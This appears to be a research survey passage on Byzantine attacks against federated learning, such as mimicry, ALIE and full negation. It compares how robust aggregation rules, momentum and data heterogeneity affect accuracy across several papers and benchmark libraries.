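The term "mimicry" does not always mean sending an exact copy of an honest message. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) models companies whose subsidiaries exchange messages. In its mimicry attack, a malicious subsidiary picks an honest message at random and multiplies it by a constant. Unless the constant is 1, no honest participant sent the resulting message. Because the attacker picks its target at random each time, it doesn't consistently over-count any one participant, which largely removes the lasting bias that makes mimicry harmful.

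### Later attacks called "mimic"

Some later papers keep the original rule. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the malicious clients use the heuristic of Karimireddy and colleagues to choose which client to copy, then send that client's gradient.

*A Weighted Loss Approach* also copies an honest client, but picks an outlying update that has many other honest updates around it. The idea comes from ALIE, which places malicious values between the honest mean and the most extreme honest updates. Honest updates further out then look more suspicious than the copies, so a rule that discards extremes is likely to discard an honest client first. The original mimicry rule selects the client furthest along one direction, so its target may be the extreme update that a trimming rule removes. The server would still lose an honest client's data, and the trimmed mean has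 to drop all the copies as well.

Results for the two choices are hard to compare across papers. *A Weighted Loss Approach* often found its version of mimicry the most damaging of five attacks on ordinary robust rules, while *FedSECA* (2024) found that mimicry had little effect in most of its tests.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* uses the name "Mimic" for an attack that does not copy any client. The malicious clients behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the average of the honest gradients, which is full negation at strength 2 with a delayed start. In the paper's MNIST experiment, 3 of the 20 clients were malicious, so the plain average would keep its original direction and 55% of its length. High accuracy in the "Mimic" results therefore indicates how well a defence handles mild full negation, not whether it avoids over-counting one client's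 data.

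## Why the attacks are run as a set

Sign-flipping, label-flipping, full negation and mimicry came from separate papers, and for several years researchers tested defences against only one or two attacks at a time. Krum and the median passed such tests and then failed under full negation in 2019.

### How the set formed

The lists of attacks grew slowly. A 2021 paper on worker momentum by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault still used two, full negation and ALIE. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* added sign-flipping and label-flipping in 2022.

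In the same year, Karimireddy and colleagues published a version of their bucketing paper that compares all five attacks. Using the one-digit-per-client MNIST split from their mimicry test, they tested Krum, the two medians and centred clipping under each attack, with and without bucketing. The attacks included their own mimicry attack, along with full negation and ALIE, which were then the strongest known attacks on clients with similar data. Bucketing improved almost every combination of rule and attack. Centred clipping again used one clipping distance for all the attacks. A researcher who tests one attack at a time can tune the defence to each, but a real server has to choose its settings before it knows the attack.

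Allouah and colleagues later used the same five attacks to test gradient clipping, and other papers have adopted parts of the list.

### How much of the list recent papers share

In four papers from 2026, the choice of attacks varies with the subject. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* combines robustness with privacy protection and runs mimicry but not label-flipping. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, a study of small groups of hospitals, leaves out mimicry and adds a random-noise attack. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* adds backdoor attacks, which teach the model to give a wrong answer to chosen inputs. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* uses only sign-flipping and label-flipping.

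The table compares these with three other 2026 papers and the 2025 ByzFL library. A dash means the source does not list the attack.

| Source | Sign-flipping | Label-flipping | Mimicry | Full negation | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues (ByzFL) | As full negation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* | Yes | Yes | In name only | Yes, as "Mimic" | Yes |
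| *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* | As full negation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
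| *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the eight include ALIE, seven include label-flipping and six include full negation. Only one includes mimicry, in which malicious clients copy an honest client. One likely reason is that neither ByzFL nor Blades, the two software packages described below, lists mimicry among its attacks, so researchers who use only the built-in attacks will not run it.

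Two entries under sign-flipping are full negation. In the paper on user-level privacy, "bit-flipping" clients all send the negated honest mean. ByzFL's example code computes one vector from all the honest updates and gives every malicious client a copy. Allouah and colleagues do the same and note that their sign-flipping equals their full negation at one strength, so such a suite has only four kinds of attack under five names.

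Longer lists of attacks can also overlap. Chen and colleagues run "SignFlip" and "UpdateFlip" as separate attacks, although reversing every sign in a vector is the same as reversing its direction. The two can differ only if the attacker applies them at different stages of training or at different strengths.

### ALIE

ALIE usually completes the set. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, observed that earlier work assumed an attacker had to send values far from the honest mean. Their attack stays inside the normal spread of the honest updates. For each coordinate $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and every malicious client sends

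$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j,$$

where $z$ is the attack strength. (The original formula adds the shift instead of subtracting it.) The shift in any single round is small, but it points the same way in every round, so it accumulates.

The attackers want the largest $z$ that a rule such as the median will still accept. With $m$ malicious clients among $n$, they need

$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$$

honest clients to lie further out than they do on the same side. Those honest clients and the attackers then form a majority, so the malicious value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues choose the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-s)/n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With 24 malicious clients among 50, $s$ is 2, the ratio is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75.

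This calculation slightly favors the attacker. Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one client, not two. Counting only honest clients gives a ratio of 24/26 and a $z$ of about 1.43. Baruch and colleagues used a $z$ of at most 1.5 in their experiments to allow for errors in the estimates.

ALIE works against Krum for a different reason. Suppose the honest updates differ only by independent noise, and let $S$ be their average squared distance from the honest mean. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2S$. Between a malicious update and an honest one it is about $(1+z^2)S$, which is also $2S$ when $z = 1$. With 10 malicious clients among 51, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores about $78S$. A malicious one scores only about $60S$,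 because nine of its neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, so Krum selects a malicious update.

Baruch and colleagues tested almost exactly this case on CIFAR-10, with 51 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and $z = 1$. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack cut that accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates and then trims the extremes. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because it mixes the shifted updates with four times as many honest ones, so the average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation.

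ALIE depends on the spread of the honest updates, so it weakens when that spread shrinks. Worker momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ cuts independent batch noise by a factor of about 14. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* tested ALIE on clients that all draw from the same data. The attack badly damaged several robust rules without momentum, but with $\beta = 0.99$ those rules performed about as well as training without an attack.

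In the ten-client example, ALIE at $z = 1$ sends 0.6 in set A and −1 in set B. In set A, every aggregate stays positive, from 0.6 under Krum to 0.88 under the plain average. In set B, ALIE sends the same value as a plain sign flip, so the results are the same, and only the plain average keeps the right direction.

### What each attack tests

The five attacks differ in the power they require and in the weakness they exploit.

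| Attack | What the attacker alters | What it must know | Do the clients collude? | Weakness it probes | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | The message | Its own update | No | Checking an update's size but not its direction | Against plain averaging at low strength, or when honest updates agree closely |
| Label-flipping | The data | Its own data | Not necessarily | Confusing wrong labels with unusual but honest data | When few clients are malicious and all hold similar data |
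| Mimicry | The message, replaced by a true copy | The target's update, plus other honest updates to choose a good target | Yes | Favouring updates that cluster together | When clients hold similar data, or the server removes duplicates |
| Full negation | The message | The honest mean | Yes | Staying close to the honest mean without keeping its direction | When its strength does not suit the rule, such as a large multiple against Krum |
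| ALIE | The message | The mean and spread of the honest updates | Yes | Trusting any value inside the honest spread | Against plain averaging, or when honest updates vary little |

Readers can use the knowledge column to decide which results apply to a real system. If the likely attackers control only their own data, the label-flipping results are the most relevant.

### Why one attack cannot stand for the others

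A defence can succeed against one attack for the same reason that it fails against another. Krum rejects values far from the rest and looks for a tight group. In set B of the ten-client example, this keeps Krum from moving the model backwards under a sign flip at strength 4, but makes it do so under mimicry, where the copies form the tight group. Plain averaging moves the model backwards under the sign flip but not under mimicry. A test with only the strong flip would therefore favour Krum, while a test with only mimicry would favour having no defence.

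Experiments with full models show similar reversals. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 10 honest clients, each holding very few digits, and 3 malicious ones. The server shortened any update longer than a fixed limit of 2, then applied nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. This defence worked well against sign-flipping, but the model failed completely under label-flipping. They explain that honest gradients grow long when data differ widely and an attack is disrupting training, so a fixed limit shortens honest updates and biases the result.

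Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), worked against both attacks. It sets the limit from the updates themselves. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, the server shortens the $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. For 3 malicious clients among 13, it shortens the four longest to the length of the fifth.

Worker momentum can cause the same kind of conflict. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99 clearly helped centred clipping against ALIE on CIFAR-10 but made it much worse against label-flipping. Centred clipping did well at $\beta = 0.9$, so the problem was the choice of $\beta$. A researcher who tuned momentum against ALIE alone would probably have chosen the wrong value.

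*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* instead mixes two attacks in a single training run, to avoid a defence that happens to suit one type of attack. Half the malicious clients flip signs, which tests whether the aggregation rule can exclude obvious outliers. The other half train on shifted labels, which are harder to tell from honest but unusual data. Because each attack has only half the malicious clients, a defence that survives 15% sign-flippers and 15% label-flippers might still fail against 30% of either. If the mixed attack succeeds, it is not possible to tell from accuracy alone which half did the damage.

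### Running the set in software

ByzFL lets a researcher describe a series of tests in one configuration file. The file lists the attacks, the aggregation rules, any preliminary step such as clipping or nearest-neighbour mixing, the numbers of malicious clients, and the levels of heterogeneity. It also sets the model, the learning rate, the momentum and the number of repetitions. ByzFL trains a model for every combination and stores the results.

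The number of runs rises quickly. The sample file published by González and colleagues specifies 10 honest clients, 1 to 4 malicious ones, three levels of heterogeneity, two aggregation rules, two attacks and three random seeds. That comes to $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 144$ training runs of 800 rounds each. Five attacks would require 360 runs. Generating the malicious vectors takes little computation, since the program already has every honest update. Most of the computation goes into training the model again for each attack.

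ByzFL offers full negation and ALIE either at a fixed strength or in a version that searches for the most damaging strength in every round. A researcher can also use the attacks and aggregation rules separately, on any set of vectors, without training a model. This makes it easy to check a new rule on small examples like the one with ten clients.

Blades is an older package for the same purpose. In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) used it to run about 1,500 trials of six aggregation rules on three datasets. Their six attacks were label-flipping, sign-flipping, random noise, full negation, ALIE and MinMax. MinMax is a relative of ALIE that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Every client took part in every round, because random sampling could give the malicious clients a majority. Li and colleagues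 concluded that earlier studies may have overrated their defences because they tested too few conditions.

Li and colleagues say they designed Blades partly so that new attacks and defences would be easy to add. But González and colleagues say that Blades mainly reproduces the experiments in its own paper, and give this as a reason for writing ByzFL.

### Why the worst result matters more than the average

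Running the set gives one accuracy figure per attack, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them. ByzFL reports the lowest. A real attacker can pick whichever attack works best, and the server cannot know the choice in advance. An average would suit an attacker who picked one at random.

Suppose one defence reaches 95% accuracy under four attacks and 10% under a fifth, while another reaches 75% under all five. The first has the higher average, 78% against 75%, but anyone who discovers its weak point can reduce its accuracy to 10%.

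Allouah and colleagues found such a gap on MNIST with 3 malicious clients among 15 and extreme heterogeneity. The fixed clipping limit that had done well against sign-flipping reached only 25% accuracy under the worst of the five attacks, while ARC reached 75% under its worst. Training without malicious clients reached at least 98.5%.

Near-duplicate attacks also distort the worst-case figure less than the average. If a suite includes the same attack under two names, the average counts that weakness twice, but the worst-case figure does not change. Adding a new attack can only lower the worst-case figure or leave it unchanged. The same defence will therefore tend to have a better worst-case figure when tested on two attacks than on five, so these figures are comparable across papers only if the papers ran the same attacks at similar strengths. Even then, the figure is an upper limit on what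 the defence would achieve against an attacker free to send anything.

The minimum accuracy across attacks has two practical drawbacks. It is sensitive to chance, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to fall below the true lowest value. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a single malicious client among 17, the median without clipping had a worst case of 13.7% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points over five seeds. The minimum also does not show which attack was responsible, so ByzFL plots a curve of accuracy over time for each attack, as well as a grid of worst-case accuracies for each malicious fraction and level of heterogeneity. In an example from González and colleagues, with 2 malicious clients and 10 honest ones holding very different data, the curves show that the trimmed mean does well against the optimised ALIE and badly against the other two attacks.

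### The case for a common set

The main argument for a shared list of attacks is that it lets readers compare defences. González and colleagues complain that most results come from researchers' own code, with different assumptions about the attacker and different measures of success. A new defence can then look better than an old one just because its test was easier.

Running the shared list of five attacks also takes little computation, because each has a short formula and none requires the attacker to train a separate model. On small image datasets, the attacks can be repeated many times. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reports on 1,512 experiments, each run with five seeds, for 7,560 runs in all. Its experiments and those of Allouah and colleagues use the same seeds, 1 to 5, which makes it easier for others to repeat them.

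Papers use the same attack name for different formulas, so reproducing a result requires the formula itself, along with the attack's strength, the number of malicious clients and the data split. A published configuration file records most of these, and the accompanying code shows which formula the name refers to.

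## Effects across datasets and levels of heterogeneity

An attack that barely affects a defence on one dataset can ruin the model on another. Heterogeneity accounts for much of the difference. A strange update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no defence can always tell the two apart.

### An error that no defence can remove

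The theorem measures heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, a bound on how far the honest clients' gradients lie from their average:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla f_i(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Here $f_i$ is the error on client $i$'s data and $f$ is the average error of the $H$ honest clients. Unlike $\rho^2$ in the definition of a robust aggregator, $\zeta^2$ leaves out the noise from small batches. For any training algorithm, there are clients with smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them malicious, for which the final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

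$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\ \ge\ C\,\delta\,\zeta^2,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so longer training does not help.

In an example with ten clients and one parameter $\theta$, client $i$'s error is $(\theta-a_i)^2/2$, which is smallest at $\theta=a_i$. Seven clients have $a_i=0$, and the other three send messages as if $a_i=10$. The best model for the honest clients is $\theta=0$ if those three are malicious and $\theta=3$, the average, if they are honest. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever it returns is at least 1.5 away from one of the two answers.

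More generally, suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the clients have $a_i=D$ and the rest have $a_i=0$. If all the clients are honest, $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)D^2$. The two possible answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the squared error in the worse case is at least $\delta^2D^2/4$. This bound equals $\delta\zeta^2/(4(1-\delta))$. With the numbers above, $\zeta^2$ is 21 and the bound is 2.25, the square of 1.5.

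Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that a robust rule combined with worker momentum comes within a constant factor of this limit. After enough rounds, its squared gradient norm is of order $c\,\delta\zeta^2$, where $c$ is the constant in the rule's guarantee. A better rule can lower $c$ but can't remove the factor $\delta\zeta^2$. Because the bound multiplies the malicious fraction $\delta$ by the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$, an increase in either does more harm when the other is large.

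The theorem proves only that hard cases exist and does not predict accuracy on any particular dataset. But Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues saw a server make this kind of mistake on CIFAR-10, in a run with no attackers and $\alpha=0.1$. One client held almost only images of a single class, and another held nearly all the images of a different class. The aggregation program, written by a language model, cut a client's weight to a fifth if its update repeatedly pointed against the others' average. It penalised the one-class client in 11 rounds and the other in four. The language model had identified the one-class client as honest in round 21 but left the rule in place. Any loss of accuracy was too small to measure. Over the last ten rounds the program averaged 63.25%, against 62.86% for plain averaging.

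### When the limit disappears

The limit depends on clients whose data pull the model towards incompatible answers. A model with enough parameters may be able to fit every client's examples at once, and then all the honest gradients are zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this overparameterised case by letting the permitted spread shrink with the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla f_i(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\le B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

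They proved that training can then bring the gradient as close to zero as desired, despite the malicious clients, if $B^2 < 1/(60\,c\,\delta)$. Honest updates increasingly agree during training, so an attack stands out most near the end. The server needs a rule whose error shrinks as the updates converge, and the error of centred clipping with a fixed distance $\tau$ does not adapt in this way.

The condition is strict. With $c=1$ and a fifth of the clients malicious, $B^2$ must be below 1/12, so a typical honest gradient can differ from the mean by at most about 29% of the mean's length. In the ten-client example, where $\delta=0.3$, the limit is 0.056. Both sets exceed it, with corresponding ratios of 0.16 for set A, whose clients are similar, and 4 for set B. The factor of 60 may be an artefact of the proof, so real training might tolerate more. But an 11-million-parameter network still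 loses accuracy to attacks when the clients' data differ strongly, even though it has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has training images.

### The same attacks on similar and uneven data

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) ran the same tests on CIFAR-10 both with an identical mixture of classes on every client and with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$. Three of the ten clients were malicious. The table shows runs with worker momentum, ten local steps per round and 1,000 rounds. Nearest-neighbour mixing preceded each older robust rule. For ALIE and full negation, the attackers tried several strengths and used the one that pushed the aggregate farthest from the honest mean.

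| Method | Similar data, worst attack | α = 0.1, no attack | α = 0.1, ALIE | α = 0.1, full negation (ε from 10 to 100) | α = 0.1, label-flipping | α = 0.1, sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.00% | 69.88% | 23.59% | 10.00% | 55.24% | 63.96% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.57% | 76.92% | 15.89% | 67.22% | 61.44% | 58.70% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.56% | 77.01% | 11.27% | 68.29% | 63.47% | 59.22% |
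| Geometric median | 80.75% | 76.66% | 12.07% | 68.19% | 68.92% | 51.29% |
| Krum | 79.89% | 70.07% | 18.77% | 62.95% | 52.31% | 39.56% |
| Centred clipping | 37.79% | 76.54% | 25.45% | 36.51% | 69.11% | 61.91% |
| PRODIGY | 80.10% | 66.15% | 57.16% | 66.08% | 57.86% | 46.65% |

When clients held similar data, five of the six robust methods kept about 80% accuracy under every attack. At $\alpha=0.1$, the worst-case accuracy of the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum fell to between 11% and 19%, compared with 10% for random guessing. ALIE caused all four of these worst cases, and without it the median's would have been 58.70%. ALIE's shift grows with the spread of the honest updates, which is much larger when clients hold different data.

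PRODIGY, the defence that Ergisi and colleagues propose, multiplies two scores for each client. The first is high if the client's update lies close to others, not counting its nearest neighbours. The second measures how much the updates in the client's immediate neighbourhood vary. Attackers who all send the same vector get a score of zero because their updates do not vary. Sign-flipping clients send different vectors, and PRODIGY handles this attack worst. It also loses about ten points of accuracy when there is no attack.

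Malinovsky and colleagues tested how the damage from full negation depends on heterogeneity by varying $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more uneven data. They trained with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each weight matrix separately. Eight of the 25 clients ran the attack at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the server took the geometric median after bucketing in pairs. Accuracy was 69.1% at $\alpha=0.1$, 86.9% at $\alpha=1$ and 90.1% at $\alpha=10$, so most of the loss had disappeared by $\alpha=1$. Heterogeneity alone did not cause the low accuracy at $\alpha=0.1$, because a run without attackers reached 88.0%.

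Bucketing probably made the attack more harmful in that test. The server formed 12 pairs and one single, and with eight malicious clients, an average of 6.9 of the 13 buckets contain a malicious update. That is more than half, so the geometric median has no robustness guarantee. The attack still did little harm when clients had similar data, because a bucket that mixes an honest update with a weakly negated mean points in roughly the right direction.

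### Reducing heterogeneity at its source

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* tests more directly whether heterogeneity causes the damage, because its method changes the honest clients' updates but not the aggregation rule. Each client multiplies its loss on an example by the target share of that example's class, which the server announces in advance, divided by the class's share in the client's own data. If the target is equal shares, a client with 80% dogs and 20% cats gives each dog a weight of 0.625 and each cat a weight of 2.5. Its gradient then resembles that of a client with balanced data.

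The experiments used 17 clients and four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and Purchase100, which contains shopping records in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all of training, four robust rules (the two medians, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum) and five attacks. The last column gives the results with the reweighting added.

| Dataset | 2 malicious, α = 3 | 2 malicious, α = 0.3 | 6 malicious, α = 3 | 6 malicious, α = 0.3 | 6 malicious, α = 0.3, reweighted |
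|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.6% | 91.9% | 86.1% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.1% | 72.6% | 64.7% | 41.2% | 70.8% |
| Purchase100 | 70.4% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 15.9% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 38.9% |

Reweighting recovered most of the lost performance on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and much of it on the other two datasets. The aggregation rules, attacks and data were the same, so disagreement between honest updates must have caused much of the damage.

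Reweighting cannot help in the one-digit-per-client tests, because it multiplies all of a client's examples by the same number, which leaves the direction of the client's gradient unchanged. Malicious clients can also lie about their data if the server computes the target shares from what clients report. *A Weighted Loss Approach* tested the most distorting lie, in which the attackers all claim to hold only the rarest class, and the server took the geometric median of the reports. On CIFAR-10 with six attackers and $\alpha=0.3$, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 33.8%, still well above the 24.5% without reweighting.

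### Easy and hard datasets

The table also shows how testing only on an easy dataset with few attackers can hide the effect of heterogeneity. With two malicious clients, making the data more uneven caused a loss of 1.7 points on MNIST and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. With six, the loss on MNIST was 27 points.

Malinovsky and colleagues compared four image datasets at $\alpha=0.1$. They made 5 of 25 clients malicious and aggregated with the geometric median after bucketing. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table shows results under full negation at $\varepsilon=1$, with the server either scaling the whole update to a fixed length or using Muon.

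| Dataset | Fixed-length step, no attack | Fixed-length step, attack | Muon, no attack | Muon, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.3% | 87.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.0% | 34.8% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.8% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% |

The attack reduced accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the two CIFAR datasets, but difficulty does not fully explain the differences. With Muon, accuracy fell by 4 points on CIFAR-100 and nearly 10 on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 is harder. The number of classes may matter. Under the common Dirichlet formula, $\alpha=0.1$ gives a client roughly two main classes out of ten, but about ten out of a hundred, so any two clients are more likely to share main classes on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 runs also lasted 200 rounds longer.

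The optimiser made at least as much difference as the dataset, though part of its effect may be due to tuning. Malinovsky and colleagues chose the learning rates on CIFAR-10 and reused them on the other three datasets, which could have disadvantaged the fixed-length step.

An attack can harm some classes much more than the average accuracy suggests. In the CIFAR-10 runs with Muon, the attack at $\varepsilon=1$ left 78.4% accuracy over the ten classes but only 26.1% on the worst class, compared with 72.4% without an attack. When few clients hold a class, a model trained with a robust rule can lose almost all its accuracy on that class while its average accuracy stays fairly high.

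The same team found much smaller effects on language models. They trained a 38-million-parameter model for 1,200 rounds on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Seven clients were honest and two ran full negation at $\varepsilon=5$. The table gives perplexity per byte of text (lower is better).

| Optimiser | No attack | Full negation, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient steps | 5.038 | 8.035 |
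| Fixed-length steps | 3.620 | 3.599 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.315 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.876 |

Three of the four optimisers were almost unaffected. The geometric median prevented real damage, since the attack would have turned a plain average into $(7-10)/9$, or minus a third, of the honest mean. The median probably worked because the clients had similar data, each receiving a share of the same stream of stories. The three resistant optimisers also rescale their steps, which makes up for a shortened aggregate.

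*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* includes a smaller language test, in which 20 clients, three of them malicious, trained a 0.4-million-parameter model on passages of Shakespeare. With fixed-length steps, perplexity per character stayed between 10.1 and 10.7 under every attack and aggregation rule. That is high for a choice among only 65 characters, so the model was still poor and the test could show little difference between the attacks.

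### The kind of difference between clients

Clients can differ in which classes they hold, as in a Dirichlet split, or in how their examples of the same class look. Ergisi and colleagues tested the second kind of difference on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten letters and digits, with clients holding images from different writers. Six of the 20 clients (30%) were malicious, the same share as in their CIFAR-10 test.

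Label-flipping did much less harm on FEMNIST than in the CIFAR-10 test. On FEMNIST, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all kept about 84% accuracy, against 88% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean lost between 13 and 18 points. FEMNIST is probably less affected because writers share most of the alphabet, so honest clients agree about which shapes go with which labels, and a client with wrong labels disagrees with all of them. When classes are split unevenly across clients, wrong labels are harder to distinguish from a rare class.

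ALIE was as destructive as before. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum ended at 5% to 6% accuracy, while PRODIGY kept 82.72%. The geometric median averaged 21.86% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 22 points, so it evidently withstood the attack in some runs and failed in others.

The most extreme split gives each client one class. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* sorts the MNIST images by digit and cuts them into consecutive blocks for 20 clients, three of them malicious. All runs used momentum and nearest-neighbour mixing. Plain sign-flipping lowered accuracy the most, to between 76.5% and 78.8% with an ordinary momentum method, 81.8% when the learning rate decayed, and 86% when the server also fixed the length of its steps. Label-flipping, with labels shifted by five places, left accuracy between about 88% and 96%, as did the delayed full negation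 that the paper calls "Mimic".

The data split explains why sign-flipping could do more harm than full negation at twice the strength. With so few attackers, full negation at $\varepsilon=2$ only shortens the average. A sign-flipping client pushes the model to misclassify that client's own digit, and few honest clients have images of that digit to counteract this.

Accuracy also changes in large steps on this split. One label-flipping result is 91.9% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points over three seeds. Two runs at about 89% and one at about 98% would produce those figures, and 89% is roughly the accuracy of a model that learns nine of the ten digits. A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore mean that one of them learned the tenth digit in one more run.

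### Why studies rank the attacks differently

The worst attack depends first on the aggregation rule. Malinovsky and colleagues tested five rules on CIFAR-10 with Muon, each after bucketing in pairs, with 5 of 25 clients malicious and $\alpha=0.1$:

| Rule | No attack | Full negation, ε = 0.1 | Full negation, ε = 1 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
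| Geometric median | 88.0% | 83.9% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Centred clipping | 76.3% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 60.3% | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 46.7% |

Krum did slightly worse under the weaker negation than under the stronger one, while the coordinate-wise median lost 32 more points under the stronger one, as the analysis of full negation predicts. Centred clipping did better under the weak attack than with no attack, so gaps of a few points in this table are weak evidence of a real difference. The runs without attackers also divided the data among 25 honest clients instead of 20.

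Mimicry looks mild in the CIFAR-10 table, although *A Weighted Loss Approach* often found it the most damaging attack. The attackers in the table copied a fixed honest client and made up a fifth of the clients, whereas those in *A Weighted Loss Approach* copied an outlying update and made up as many as 8 of 17 clients.

Steps before aggregation can also change how the attacks rank. Without bucketing, adding nearest-neighbour mixing before the coordinate-wise median raised accuracy under mimicry from 29.9% to 84.8%. For the geometric median without bucketing, mixing raised accuracy under mimicry from 78.1% to 84.7% but lowered it under full negation at $\varepsilon=1$ from 76.2% to 67.1%. Accuracies under the three attacks were within two points of each other before mixing, but afterwards full negation was clearly the most damaging.

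Mixing can backfire in this way because the malicious vector is short and lies near the centre of widely scattered honest updates. All five copies can then be among the 20 nearest neighbours of every honest update, and so make up a quarter of each mixture, compared with a fifth of a plain average.

Worker momentum also helps some rules and hurts others under sign-flipping on uneven data. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Ergisi and colleagues at $\alpha=0.1$, momentum raised the accuracy of plain averaging under sign-flipping from 10.00% to 63.96%. It lowered the accuracy of the median with mixing from 67.75% to 58.70%, and of Krum with mixing from 67.84% to 39.56%. They suggest that averaging benefits because it treats all updates alike, whereas a robust rule sometimes takes a malicious update for an honest one. In one round of their experiment, a sign-flipping client's update was closer to an honest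 client's update than another honest client's update was.

Too much momentum can make an attack more damaging. Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon with and without the full-negation attack at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attack reduced performance by 0.6 points without momentum, 4.7 at $\beta=0.9$ and 14.4 at $\beta=0.97$.

### Where averaging and robust rules agree across studies

In several of these experiments, the plain average beat the robust rules when the attacks were weak and the data uneven. It was the best method against sign-flipping in the CIFAR-10 runs with momentum described above, and against all three attacks in the Muon comparison.

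Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues measured a reason for this on CIFAR-10, with 3 of 10 clients flipping labels and $\alpha=0.5$. Plain averaging reached 78.93% accuracy, the trimmed mean 71.94%, the median 71.19% and Krum 52.70%. The researchers estimated that malicious clients contributed 29.1% of the aggregate under averaging, 27.0% under the trimmed mean and 26.7% under the median. The trimmed mean and median therefore barely reduced the attackers' influence, and they also discarded honest information. Krum cut the malicious share to 0.8%, but its accuracy was no higher than without an attack. The order of the first three rules is suggestive at best, because the test used only two seeds and the standard deviation for averaging was 5.5 points.

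Krum's weakness without attackers is more consistent. It trailed averaging by about 34 points both in that study and in the Muon comparison, although the two used different values of $\alpha$, optimisers and numbers of clients. Nearest-neighbour mixing removed the gap in tests by Ergisi and colleagues, where Krum reached 70.07% and averaging 69.88% on unevenly split CIFAR-10 without an attack.

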